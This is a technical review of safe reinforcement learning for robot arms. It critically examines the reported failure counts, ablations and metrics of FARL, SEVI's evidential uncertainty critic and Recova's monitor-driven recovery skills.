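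O(ε_rec) can be large when the recovery policy is poor. The simulated walker, for example, fell more often with a weak recovery policy than with none. The theorem also assumes that C_H is correct, so it doesn't account for false alarms or missed failures. It is best read as a list of conditions under which overriding should help, which need testing on each task.

### Learning from the recovery policy's actions

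After an override, Li and colleagues store the action the robot executed, together with the reward and the next state. Recovery RL instead relabels the step with the proposed action. Li and colleagues then train the task policy with PPO on the combined record.

FARL is therefore open to the known objection to treating the recovery policy's actions as the task policy's own in PPO. In simulated walking, when Daneshmand and colleagues left executed recovery actions in the update, PPO's loss reached about 10 million, versus about 0.001 when they masked those steps. The recovery actions were so unlikely under the task policy that the ratio ρ became very large, and PPO's clipping does not cap a rising ratio when the advantage is negative. FARL's training did not collapse in this way. Its task policy starts competent, and both policies learn from demonstrations on the same arm, so their actions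 may be more alike. Training could still have a milder bias.

Training on the stored actions may also improve the task policy. If a retreat is better than average, PPO makes the task policy more likely to retreat by itself next time. If the retreat only loses time, its advantage is negative, and PPO makes the task policy less likely to choose it. The risky proposal that triggered the override is not stored, so its probability falls only as other actions become more likely.

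Daneshmand and colleagues' masked gradient would not completely remove the bias, because FARL decides whether to override based on the proposed action and the next few actions in the forecast as well as the state. An engineer could still test how much the stored recovery actions matter by training FARL with and without them.

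## FARL's results in simulation and on a Franka arm

Li and colleagues tested FARL on four simulated tasks and on three tasks with a real arm. In all seven, the robot failed less often during practice than it did with Uni-O4, the learning method FARL builds on, which has no safety critic or recovery policy. The simulated robot still failed as often as once every 295 steps. The main reported results from the real arm are 73.1% fewer failures, counted in time steps rather than human interventions, and an 11.3% gain in performance over FARL's own starting policy rather than over Uni-O4.

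### Four tasks with failures built in

The simulated tasks make up a benchmark called FailureBench. Li and colleagues adapted them from Meta-World, a set of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm. A Meta-World policy receives the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal instead of camera images (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-World+*). Each of its actions moves the gripper and sets how far the fingers are open.

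| Task | What the robot has to do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | Push a puck to a target | The puck leaves the workspace |
| Bounded Soccer | Hit a ball into a goal | The ball crosses a boundary |
| Fragile Push Wall | Push a fragile object to a target behind a wall | The object touches the wall |
| Obstructed Push | Push an object to a target past a fragile vase | Anything hits the vase |

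The boundaries represent a table's edge or the limit of the arm's reach, beyond which a person would have to fetch the object. In the other two tasks, even the gentlest contact with the wall or the vase counts as a breakage.

The task demonstrations came from a policy trained with an earlier algorithm, BAC, and were of medium quality, which left room to improve through practice. FARL's world model also learned from 20,000 to 200,000 steps of failed runs per task. Meta-World episodes normally last at most 500 steps, so these runs must include at least 40 failures for the task with the least data and 400 for the task with the most. The totals below exclude these failures.

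### Failures over a million steps

Li and colleagues let each method practise for a million steps and counted the episodes that contained a failure. FARL had 43.6% fewer of these episodes than Uni-O4 on average, and 65.8% fewer in the task where it helped most. If the average is a simple mean over the four tasks, the reduction in the other three averaged about 36%. The larger reductions were in Bounded Soccer, where the ball keeps rolling after the robot hits it, and in Obstructed Push.

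Lei and colleagues gave Uni-O4 no safety constraint, so it can learn to avoid failures only from the task reward. FARL's final returns in simulation were similar to or higher than Uni-O4's, on a scale where a scripted expert scores 100.

The table gives FARL's failure counts as rates. The last column applies each rate to an arm that takes five actions a second, as the team's real arm does.

| Task | Episodes with a failure | Steps per failure | Time per failure at 5 Hz |
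|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,138 | 3.8 minutes |
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,052 | 3.5 minutes |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 522 | 1.7 minutes |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 295 | 59 seconds |

These rates are averages over the whole practice period, so they may have been higher at the start and lower at the end. Even so, having a person replace a broken object every minute would be impractical in a laboratory.

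The share of episodes that failed was also high. If an episode without a failure lasts 500 steps, a million steps can include at most 2,000 such episodes. At least 63% of the Fragile Push Wall episodes and at least 30% of the Bounded Soccer episodes must therefore have contained a failure. Failures must also have cut episodes short, because 3,393 failed episodes of 500 steps each would take more than a million steps.

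This affects the comparison with Uni-O4, because a robot that fails often has shorter episodes and so starts more of them. If every failure came at step 100 and ended the episode, a robot that failed in 60% of its episodes would average 260 steps per episode and fail about 2,300 times in a million steps. One that failed in 40% would average 340 steps and fail about 1,200 times. The second robot's failure count would be 49% lower, although its chance of failing in any one episode would be only a third lower. The count per million steps suits a laboratory with a fixed amount of robot time. A laboratory that plans a fixed number of episodes can expect a smaller reduction than 43.6%.

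### Replacing the critic or the recovery policy

Li and colleagues replaced parts of FARL one at a time to find out which mattered. One variant replaced the world model's forecast with Recovery RL's safety critic, a small network that estimates long-term risk directly. The other kept the forecast but replaced the recovery policy with a planning method called *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI). The table gives the average number of failed episodes and the spread between runs.

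| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With MPPI planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 ± 52 | 1,251 ± 293 | 1,112 ± 180 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 ± 121 | 1,687 ± 131 | 2,023 ± 280 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 ± 43 | 4,234 ± 57 | 3,753 ± 13 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 ± 711 | 2,175 ± 128 | 2,229 ± 727 |

FARL had the lowest average in every task, but the evidence is strong only in Bounded Soccer and Fragile Push Wall, where the differences are much larger than the spreads. In Obstructed Push, FARL led the two variants by 260 and 314 episodes, but its own runs varied by 711, so the lead could be due to chance. The Bounded Push results are also uncertain, since each variant's spread is about as large as the difference between its average and FARL's. Each method was probably run three times, because every average is a whole number or ends in a third or two-thirds, and Li and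 colleagues state that they used three runs for their table of returns.

When Recovery RL's critic replaced FARL's, failures rose by 92% in Bounded Soccer and by 14% to 32% in the other tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that predicting a sequence of future states is more accurate than estimating the risk in one step. This is plausible for a rolling ball, whose path depends on how the robot has just hit it. But the two critics score risk on different scales, and the paper does not report their thresholds or how often each triggered an override. A critic with too loose a threshold would miss more failures even if its predictions were just as good. Running each critic at several thresholds would separate the two explanations. The rest of FARL was also left unchanged, so the experiment does not compare FARL with the complete Recovery RL system.

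The MPPI variant samples many action sequences and uses the world model to predict each one's reward and failures. It discards the sequences whose risk is above the threshold and follows the remaining one with the highest expected return. In Bounded Soccer, it had more than twice as many failures as the learned recovery policy.

In Recovery RL's block tasks, by contrast, planning worked much better than a learned recovery policy. The planners' different goals may explain part of the contrast. Recovery RL's planner minimized risk, while the MPPI variant maximized return within the risk limit, so it could choose a plan that barely met the limit. FARL's recovery policy also had better data for the task, because it learned from 120 demonstrated recoveries. The world model learned only from task demonstrations and failures, so the planner relied on predictions about movements that were rare in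 the model's training data. The result may therefore be stronger evidence for the value of recovery demonstrations than against planning.

### Comparison with constrained methods

Li and colleagues also compared FARL with three methods that train a single policy to keep failures within a limit. Two of them, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, were also compared with SafeExplorer on simulated walking robots. The third, P3O, adds a penalty to PPO's objective when the policy is expected to exceed the limit. All three started from the same pretrained policy as FARL. The table gives their average returns over three runs after practice.

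| Method | Bounded Push | Bounded Soccer | Fragile Push Wall | Obstructed Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARL | 4,594 ± 51 | 2,277 ± 554 | 3,220 ± 67 | 1,227 ± 12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 421 ± 841 | 405 ± 335 | 269 ± 696 | 544 ± 388 |
| P3O | 95 ± 62 | 599 ± 654 | −279 ± 531 | 456 ± 349 |
| CPO | 156 ± 212 | 693 ± 268 | −995 ± 1,140 | 47 ± 37 |

Li and colleagues report that FARL did better by over 800% on average, but percentages work badly here because some returns are negative. FARL's mean return over the four tasks is 6.9 times that of PPO-Lagrangian, which has the highest mean return of the three competitors.

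The negative returns are odd because, according to McLean and colleagues, Meta-World's current rewards run from 0 to 10 per step, so an episode's total cannot fall below zero. FailureBench may subtract something for collisions, or it may use Meta-World's older rewards, which in one task start slightly below zero and reach about 1,200 per step. McLean and colleagues warn that results under the two versions are not comparable, so comparing these returns with those in other Meta-World papers requires checking the version first.

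Li and colleagues interpret the result as a "fundamental incompatibility" between standard safe reinforcement learning and pretrained policies. Earlier work supports the observation but suggests that the problem can be fixed. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) took policies pretrained on recordings under a cost limit and continued training them with a Lagrangian method. In a simulated task called BallCircle, this earned a reward of 177, compared with 242 for learning without pretraining.

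Chen and colleagues identify two causes:

- The pretrained cost critic is pessimistic about actions that are missing from the recordings, so the policy stays close to what it already does and hardly improves.
- The penalty weight λ from pretraining does not suit practice. In BallCircle, one pretraining method ended with a λ of about 1,500, while practice needed about 0.65.

Their method, Marvel, corrects both. Before practice, it re-estimates the pretrained policy's values from the recordings, without the pessimism. During practice, a controller raises λ quickly when costs exceed the limit and adjusts it more gently near the limit. Marvel earned 604 in BallCircle and kept the cost just under its limit of 20. The run that earned 177 used the same controller, so the improvement came from re-estimating the values. Marvel shows that a Lagrangian method can make good use of a pretrained policy.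 However, Chen and colleagues tested it on simulated navigation and locomotion, so it might do less well at pushing objects.

Li and colleagues pretrained their policy without a cost limit, so the pessimistic critic may not have been a problem in their comparison. The penalty weight could still have been a problem if it started so high that the policy stopped performing a task it had already learned. Li and colleagues say they tuned the competing methods carefully, but they did not include Marvel or any other method designed for pretrained policies.

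FARL also had more information than its baselines, because it learned from recorded recoveries and failures while they apparently had only the pretrained policy. Recovery RL's comparison was more even because most of its baselines shared its pretrained critic.

The paper also gives no failure counts for PPO-Lagrangian, P3O or CPO, so it is unclear whether they were less safe than FARL. They could have been just as safe and only earned less reward, as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian did compared with SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah.

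### Three tasks on a real arm

For the hardware tests, the team used a Franka Emika Panda arm and three tasks similar to those in FailureBench.

- **Fragile Push Wall.** The arm pushes an object to a target behind a wall. The team treated the object as fragile and counted any collision with the wall as a breakage.
- **Disturbed Push.** The arm pushes an object to a target while a person moves a decorative flower around at random. The arm has to avoid the flower.
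- **Bounded Soccer.** The arm uses its gripper to kick a ball towards a target on uneven artificial turf. A ball that rolls over the boundary is a failure.

The detection program YOLOv8 and a colour filter find the objects in the camera images. At five updates a second, a ball rolling at half a metre per second travels 10 cm between decisions, so the critic has to identify a bad kick before the gripper makes it. Some bad kicks may be impossible to predict. Li and colleagues show on their project page that when a script pushes the ball straight forward each time, the uneven turf still sends it in different directions.

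Each method had 50 practice episodes per task, after an operator had spent 30 to 60 minutes recording demonstrations, recoveries and failures. The team reported 40 to 80 recordings "for three types of demonstration". The operator staged about 13 to 27 failures per task if that is the total, split equally among the types, or 40 to 80 if it is the number for each type. The second range may be more than Uni-O4 could cause in 50 episodes.

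Counting the staged failures, FARL may not have reduced the total number of failures in a run as short as 50 episodes, although staged failures may do less harm than those during practice. The preparation is more clearly worthwhile when the robot practises for longer or when several training runs share the same critic and recovery policy.

### What the 73.1% reduction counts

In the abstract, Li and colleagues report a 73.1% reduction in intervention-requiring failures. In the full paper and the workshop version, they label the chart behind this percentage as the total number of "failure state-action pairs" in 50 episodes, but on their project page they label the same chart as the total number of intervention-requiring failures.

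Failing state-action pairs can fall by much more than human interventions, because each pair is a single time step. If a ball stays outside the boundary for two seconds before the episode ends, the program records ten failing pairs at five steps a second, but a person has to fetch the ball only once. In an invented example, Uni-O4 fails in 20 episodes for ten steps each, which makes 200 failing pairs, and FARL fails in 18 episodes for three steps each, which makes 54. Failing pairs fall by 73%, but interventions fall by only 10%.

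The two counts would agree if every episode stopped at its first failing step. The simulated episodes seem to have ended early after a failure, so the real ones may have too, but neither version of the paper states this. The simulation results don't have this ambiguity because they count failed episodes.

According to the paper's abstract, the code is available through the project page. The page charts the real-robot failures but doesn't give exact counts or the number of repeated runs. It also includes recordings of the 50-episode training runs for both methods, so a viewer could count how often someone had to step in.

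If each method had only one run per task, chance could explain part of the difference. This matters most in Disturbed Push, because a person moving a flower at random cannot repeat the same movements for the second method.

### Where the 11.3% gain comes from

The 11.3% performance figure is FARL's average improvement over its own starting returns in the three tasks. The table shows the same calculation for both methods, using the returns Li and colleagues report.

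| Task | Uni-O4, before → after | Gain | FARL, before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile Push Wall | 343 → 369 | 7.5% | 350 → 364 | 3.9% |
| Disturbed Push | 263 → 308 | 17.4% | 321 → 385 | 19.6% |
| Bounded Soccer | 513 → 616 | 20.1% | 579 → 639 | 10.4% |
| Average | | 15.0% | | 11.3% |

By this measure, Uni-O4 improved more than FARL, but it also started lower in every task, which makes a large percentage gain easier. After practice, FARL was ahead by 24.7% in Disturbed Push and 3.7% in Bounded Soccer, and behind by 1.5% in Fragile Push Wall.

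According to the project page, both methods began with the same pretrained policy and the same amount of exploration noise, yet FARL's starting return was 2% higher in Fragile Push Wall, 22% higher in Disturbed Push and 13% higher in Bounded Soccer. Chance could explain these differences, since the starting returns had spreads of 121 to 150. Alternatively, the team may have measured FARL's starting return with the recovery policy switched on. This would have raised the return before any practice, and the 11.3% would not include that benefit.

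If the starting policies were identical and their scores differed only by chance, the best estimate of each starting return is the average of the two measurements. Relative to that estimate, FARL gained 17.9% on average and Uni-O4 gained 8.3%. Which method seems to have learned more therefore depends on the starting return used.

The final returns are also weak evidence that FARL makes the robot better at the task. FARL's largest lead over Uni-O4 was 76 points, in Disturbed Push, where the spreads were 80 for Uni-O4 and 87 for FARL. The differences in the other two tasks were also smaller than the spreads. These results are consistent with FARL making the robot safer without reducing its performance.

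Practice also made the robot more consistent, which Li and colleagues count among its benefits. In Fragile Push Wall, the spread of returns fell from 123 to 14 for FARL and from 121 to 9 for Uni-O4, so this improvement did not depend on the critic or the recovery policy.

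## SEVI and the critic that knows when it is unsure

FARL's critic can rate an action as safe only because the training data contain no example of that action going wrong. SEVI, the system by Shithil and Liu, adds an estimate of how much data supports each risk score. The recovery policy takes over when the risk is high or too little data supports the score. On a real arm learning to plug in a USB connector, adding the data check cut unsafe events by about half.

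### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose an arm has pushed the same kind of glass a thousand times, and the glass tipped over in 5% of the pushes because of tiny differences in contact. More recordings would not help the critic predict whether the next push will tip the glass, because of *aleatoric uncertainty*, the randomness in the task itself. If someone replaces the glass with a tall, thin vase, the critic may still estimate a 5% risk, although its training data contains no vases. The uncertainty caused by this lack of data is *epistemic uncertainty*, and it shrinks as the robot records more pushes of vases.

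A critic that outputs only a risk score gives 5% in both cases. UNISafe, the latent safety filter by Seo and colleagues, distinguishes the cases by comparing the predictions of several networks. SEVI's critic distinguishes them in one pass through the network, using a method from *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019).

### Four outputs and how to read them

The critic trains towards the same kind of target as Recovery RL's, a discounted risk y between 0 and 1. The program limits y to the range 0.01 to 0.99 and converts it to a scale better suited to bell curves:

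z = ln(y / (1 − y))

On this scale, a risk of 50% is 0, and the two limits are about −4.6 and 4.6. The critic models z as following a bell curve with unknown mean and variance. For each state and action, it outputs four numbers that describe what the mean and variance might be. Amini and colleagues explain the four numbers in terms of "virtual observations", as if the network had taken measurements in the same situation.

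| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | The best estimate of z |
| ν | The number of virtual observations behind that estimate |
| α | Half the number of virtual observations behind the estimate of the variance |
| β | How widely those observations scatter |

Three quantities follow directly:

- risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))
- aleatoric uncertainty = β / (α − 1)
- epistemic uncertainty = β / (ν × (α − 1))

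The last formula follows the usual rule that the variance of an average is the variance of one measurement divided by the number of measurements. For example, if m = −2, α = 3 and β = 1, the risk is 12% and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.5. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.05 with ten virtual observations and 0.5 with one. SEVI's limit for the USB task is 0.45, so the robot would carry out the action in the first case and override it in the second, although the risk score is the same.

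The conversion to z also makes rare random failures look less likely than they are. If a push leads to failure 10% of the time, with targets of 0.99 for failures and 0.01 for the rest, the average z is about −3.7, which converts back to a risk of only 2.5%. Choosing the risk threshold from test runs can partly correct for this, but the score is not a literal probability.

### The penalty for confident errors

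Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = −log p(z) + λ × |z − m| × (2ν + α)

In the first term, p(z) is the probability density of the target given the four outputs. Averaging over the unknown mean and variance gives a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution. It is centred on m, and its squared width is β(1 + ν) / (να).

The second term multiplies the size of the error by the amount of evidence. If the estimate is off by 2 and α is 3, the penalty before weighting by λ is 46 for ν = 10 but only 10 for ν = 1. An accurate estimate incurs almost no penalty, regardless of the amount of evidence. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes confident errors.

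Neither term refers to actions missing from the recordings. The method relies on the network outputting little evidence for such actions, which often happens in practice but isn't guaranteed.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, identified a deeper problem: different sets of outputs can fit the data equally well. With α = 2, for example, the pair ν = 10, β = 1 gives exactly the same predictive distribution as the pair ν = 0.1, β = 0.1. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.1 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so SEVI would allow the action with the first and override it with the second.

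The penalty favours the smaller ν, most strongly where errors are large. Meinert and colleagues found that errors early in training largely determine how small ν becomes. The score therefore reflects how quickly the network learned to predict a situation, and only comparisons between scores are meaningful. Randomness can also affect the score, because noisy situations keep producing large errors. A USB connector that catches unpredictably on the edge of a slot could look unfamiliar even after many recordings.

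Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential estimates with a direct measurement: how much an ordinary network's predictions varied when it was trained on 100 resampled data sets. The estimates differed substantially from the measured variation, especially where there were no data. They add that a relative score is enough to spot unfamiliar inputs. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, reach a similar view, mainly from classification, and interpret these methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

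SEVI only needs a detector, since a high score only hands control to the recovery policy. To check that the score also responds to data, Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of the robot getting stuck between two ports, then tested them on 50 new recordings from the same place. The uncertainty fell consistently with more training recordings. Engineers still have to find the right threshold through test runs, and they should set it again whenever they retrain the critic.

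### Two thresholds and a fixed recovery policy

SEVI runs two such critics and uses the higher risk and the higher uncertainty. The override rule is:

- if both scores are below their thresholds, the robot executes the task policy's action;
- if either score reaches its threshold, the robot executes the recovery policy's action.

To set the thresholds, Shithil and Liu tried many pairs of values on each task's 50 successful and 50 failed runs. They kept the pair that best separated safe from unsafe actions, excluding pairs that would block or allow nearly every action. For the USB task, they chose a risk threshold of 0.65 and an uncertainty threshold of 0.45. Unlike the conformal method in UNISafe, this search doesn't provide a known error rate.

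With SEVI's discount factor of 0.99, a risk threshold of 0.65 provides up to 42 steps of warning before a certain failure, if the critic is accurate. That is about four seconds at the arm's ten actions a second, much longer than Recovery RL's settings allowed. Varying both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 5% in the USB task and less than 9% in the simulated ones. Shithil and Liu do not report the effect on unsafe events, which matters more for a safety threshold.

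The recovery policy is pretrained on recoveries a person performed by remote control, 200 for the USB task and 150 for each simulated task. The training method, TD3+BC, favours actions that lower the critic's risk score but keeps the policy close to what the person did. Staying close to the recorded actions limits the damage if the critic wrongly rates an unrecorded movement as safe.

In SEVI, uncertainty can trigger a recovery but is not part of the recovery policy's reward. The policy therefore does not learn to steer towards familiar situations, whereas UNISafe's does. SEVI also lacks UNISafe's rule for halting the robot.

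### Learning to plug in a USB connector

In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. An event counted as unsafe if the arm entered a forbidden zone around other components or pressed too hard. The team trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions, then tested each final policy in 50 runs.

All the methods with overrides learned the task with SERL, a software package by Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024). SERL starts from demonstrations, 50 here, and takes half of every training batch from them. One competing method was SERL without overrides. Another combined SEVI's recovery policy with a risk-only critic based on SQRL, which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues originally designed, in *Learning to be Safe* (2020), to work without a recovery policy.

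One simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed supported, and the other was to place a square nut on a peg. Each method had five training runs per task, with 20 tests of each final policy. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run or session, followed by the final success rate.

| Method | USB connector | Block stack | Nut |
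|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, no overrides | 56, 71% | 270, 67% | 450, 52% |
| Soft actor-critic, no overrides | 49, 61% | 298, 63% | 467, 49% |
| Soft actor-critic with a penalty | 37, 70% | 281, 71% | 410, 55% |
| Risk-only critic with recovery | 35, 68% | 220, 75% | 358, 61% |
| SEVI without the uncertainty test | 32, 66% | 234, 77% | 360, 63% |
| SEVI | 15, 83% | 154, 81% | 310, 67% |

With SEVI, the real robot had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes, compared with every 5 minutes with the risk-only critic and every 3 minutes with SERL alone. Each method had only three sessions, but the sessions varied by just 3 to 7 events, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The improvement over the risk-only critic was smaller in simulation, at 30% for the blocks and 13% for the nut.

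Shithil and Liu count a continuous failure as one event, however many time steps it lasts, so their figures avoid the ambiguity in FARL's 73.1%. But an unsafe event in the USB task may not require a person to intervene, since a gripper that briefly enters a forbidden zone might be able to move out again.

The calibration took 50 failed runs, more than the 41 unsafe events that SEVI avoided per session relative to SERL. SEVI therefore reduces the total number of failures only when several sessions share the same critic, as they did here.

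SERL also did worse here than might be expected, reaching 71% success after three hours. Luo and colleagues report perfect or nearly perfect success after 25 to 50 minutes of training per policy, on tasks that included inserting a part into a circuit board. The USB task may be harder because the robot has to pick up the connector first, but a better-tuned baseline might have succeeded more often and had fewer unsafe events.

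Like FARL, SEVI stores the action the robot executed and does not relabel overridden steps. Recovery RL's robot rarely succeeded at its block task when trained this way, but SEVI's robot succeeded 81% of the time with the block stack. The constant supply of demonstrations may explain the difference, because successful task actions make up a large part of every training batch even when the recovery policy intervenes often.

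### Where the improvement comes from

Without the uncertainty test, SEVI's critic did about as well as the older risk-only critic. It had 32 unsafe events on the real arm, compared with 35 for the older critic, but slightly more than the older critic in both simulated tasks. Evidential training alone did not make the risk scores more useful, and the gain came from adding the uncertainty test.

The robot needs the risk test as well as the uncertainty test. Across the three tasks, it had 23.5% fewer unsafe events with both tests than with the risk test alone, and 31.1% fewer than with the uncertainty test alone. A critic trained on many examples of connectors jammed against a port can predict with low uncertainty that the next such push is dangerous, and only the risk test will stop that push.

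In another hardware experiment, Shithil and Liu changed only the override rule and kept the task policy, critic and thresholds fixed. They tested two kinds of recovery, backing away from an unwanted contact and getting free after becoming stuck. Adding the uncertainty test cut unsafe events from 32 to 16 for one kind and from 33 to 15 for the other. Success rose from 64% to 82% and 83%, respectively.

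The task policy did not change, so the overrides must have helped the robot finish the task, for example by backing the connector off before it jammed. Success rose by 18 and 19 points here, slightly more than the 17 points the uncertainty test added in the main experiment, so the 83% there may largely reflect help from the overrides during testing. Testing with the recovery policy switched off, as Daneshmand and colleagues did with their walking robots, would show how much the task policy itself had learned.

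It is also unclear whether the uncertainty test triggers interventions at better moments or just triggers more of them. With the same critic and risk threshold, adding the uncertainty test can only increase overrides. Lowering the risk threshold would also increase them, and Shithil and Liu do not compare the methods at equal override rates.

### Detecting failures in a changed scene

Shithil and Liu also measured how well each critic could tell failing runs from safe ones. They used *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of failing runs that raise an alarm and the share of safe runs that don't. Random guessing scores 0.5. They repeated the test after changing the scene. For the USB task, they added unfamiliar objects, rearranged cables and altered the layout around the slot. In simulation, they moved the objects and, for the blocks, also the cameras.

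The baselines for SEVI include two common ways of estimating uncertainty. An *ensemble* compares the predictions of five separately trained critics. *Dropout* runs one critic ten times, switching off random parts of the network each time. Each table cell gives balanced accuracy in the ordinary scene, then in the changed one.

| Critic | USB connector | Block stack | Nut | Time per USB decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
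| Risk only | 0.70 → 0.58 | 0.85 → 0.66 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 2.4 ms |
| Dropout | 0.73 → 0.58 | 0.82 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.54 | 4.2 ms |
| Ensemble | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.74 | 0.64 → 0.59 | 8.2 ms |
| SEVI | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.80 | 0.75 → 0.65 | 2.6 ms |

SEVI was the most accurate in every column and took about a third as long as the ensemble. The speed hardly matters for this robot, which has 100 milliseconds between actions, but it would matter more with larger networks or faster control. In failing USB runs, SEVI's first alarm came on average about 3.1 seconds after the start, compared with 4.4 seconds for the ensemble. These times do not show how long the robot had left before the failure.

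In the changed scene, SEVI still missed 43% of failing USB runs, up from 18% in the ordinary scene, and 52% of failing runs with the nut. False alarms in the USB task fell from 14% of safe runs to 9%, so the critic raised fewer correct and false alarms in the less familiar scene. A critic designed to detect unfamiliar scenes should raise more. The critic's own internal measure placed the new scenes at least seven times as far from the training data as ordinary ones. If the alarms followed the override rule, both scores stayed below their thresholds throughout the missed runs, which is the error SEVI is meant to prevent.

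In the changed scene, SEVI's critic raised false alarms in 36% of safe USB runs without the uncertainty test and in 9% with it. The test gives the critic a second reason to raise an alarm, so adding it cannot reduce false alarms if the risk scores and threshold stay the same. The two versions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their risk thresholds, so the uncertainty test may not account for all of the improvement in detection.

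Shithil and Liu tested only detection in the changed scenes and did not train a robot there, so the figure of 15 unsafe events per session applies only to the ordinary USB setup. A laboratory that rearranges its cables cannot assume the same rate and would benefit from collecting new runs and recalibrating first.

### Switching back and forth

SEVI returns control as soon as the task policy proposes an action that passes both tests. If the next proposal fails, the recovery policy takes over again. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that this can cause repeated switching near failure early in training, and that they did not optimise the recovery movements to be short or efficient. They also offer no guarantee against unsafe events. In the one hardware session they chart over time, overrides became less frequent as the task policy improved. After 175 minutes, the robot took 7.6 seconds per attempt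 with SEVI and 11.4 seconds with the risk-only critic.

*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid takeovers caused by a brief spike in uncertainty. The robot handles vials in a chemistry laboratory, using the average action of 15 networks trained on demonstrations. A hand-written controller takes over only if the networks disagree strongly several times within a short window, in more than two of the action's seven components. Jones and colleagues set the disagreement limits from successful runs, so this step does not require staged failures.

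At SEVI's ten decisions a second, requiring three high scores in a row would delay each takeover by 0.2 seconds, during which the arm could already be pressing the connector against a port. Delaying the return to normal control is safer because it doesn't slow the first response. Yang and colleagues' four-legged robot, for example, kept its recovery controller running for a second after each trigger.

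## Recova and recovery after a failure has happened

When FARL's critic misses a failure, a person has to restore the scene before the arm can continue. Recova, which Liu and colleagues released in October 2026, trains a robot to do much of this work itself. It uses a monitor instead of a safety critic, and the monitor looks for failures after they have happened.

### Finding repairs in a digital twin

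For a real robot to practise recovery, someone would have to jam or topple the objects again before every attempt. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the robot's workstation. A coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises programs) builds the twin from recordings of the real robot. The agent adjusts the objects' positions and contact properties until replaying a recorded movement in simulation produces images that match those from the real camera.

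The agent then attempts the task in the twin, and its successes become training data for the task policy. After a failure, it diagnoses the cause, gives the repair a short name such as "push the stuck ring down", and tests corrective programs. Programs that work go into a skill library, and recordings of successful repairs become training data for the recovery policy. The agent developed 25 skills for four tasks. Some restore the scene (e.g. by standing a fallen object up), some prepare for the next step (e.g. by moving an object within reach), and others change the approach (e.g. by grasping from a new angle).

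Both policies start from π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The task policy receives a description of the job as its instruction, and the recovery policy the name of the repair. A repair skill could therefore serve any task in which the same failure occurs, although Liu and colleagues leave sharing skills between tasks to future work. On the real robots, the learned recovery policy makes all the autonomous repairs.

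### Detecting a failure and checking the repair

The monitor is Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose AI model that can interpret images. It works with the two policies as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, the monitor turns the instruction and the initial images into a description of the finished task.
2. Every 10 seconds, it compares recent images with the initial scene. It reports whether the robot needs help, whether the scene is intact and which repair would fit. Every 20 seconds, it also checks whether the task is finished.
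3. If something is out of place and the recovery policy has learned the right repair, that policy gets one attempt of up to 50 seconds.
4. The monitor compares the result with the initial images. The objects may have moved, but the scene must be ready for another attempt. If it is, the arms return to their home position and the task policy starts again.
5. If the repair fails or no skill fits, a person takes over the arms and demonstrates the repair. If the task policy has stalled in an intact scene, the person demonstrates the task instead.

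After two interventions in a row, a person demonstrates the whole task, so the robot cannot alternate endlessly between failing and repairing.

The monitor typically takes 4.5 seconds to return a result, so a failure can go undetected for almost 15 seconds while the task policy keeps moving the robot. That delay is acceptable for a stuck ring, but a glass pushed off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the monitor is wrong. The monitor also relies only on images, so a cup with a fine crack could pass the check if it were upright.

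The recordings from each round of practice train the policies for the next. This follows *DAgger*, which adds human demonstrations from situations the robot reached by itself. Successful attempts and task demonstrations train the task policy, while verified repairs and repair demonstrations train the recovery policy. Both policies stay fixed during a round, as FARL's recovery policy does, but they can learn from a failure before the next round.

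### What training and recovery each contributed

Liu and colleagues tested Recova on four workstations with two arms each. The tasks were packing a pencil box, stacking four rings by size, and drawing and discarding a mahjong tile. The table converts their percentages into successes out of 20 trials per task.

| Version | Pencil box | Rings | Draw tile | Discard tile | All 80 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
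| Original task policy | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 19 (23.8%) |
| After DAgger training | 14 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 62 (77.5%) |
| With recovery skills as well | 17 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 70 (87.5%) |

More training added 43 successes, and recovery skills added 8. Recovery helped most with the pencil box and the rings, where one misplaced item can block every later step. The evidence that recovery helps is much weaker than the evidence for training, because a gap this large would appear in roughly one comparison in ten even if recovery made no difference.

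The order of the tests also affects this split. By the time Liu and colleagues added recovery, the task policy was failing in only 18 of 80 trials, and recovery removed eight of those failures. The original policy failed in 61 trials, which left more to repair, but they did not test recovery skills with it. They also did not test a second attempt without a repair. Since the task policy restarts after each repair, some of the eight extra successes may have come from trying again.

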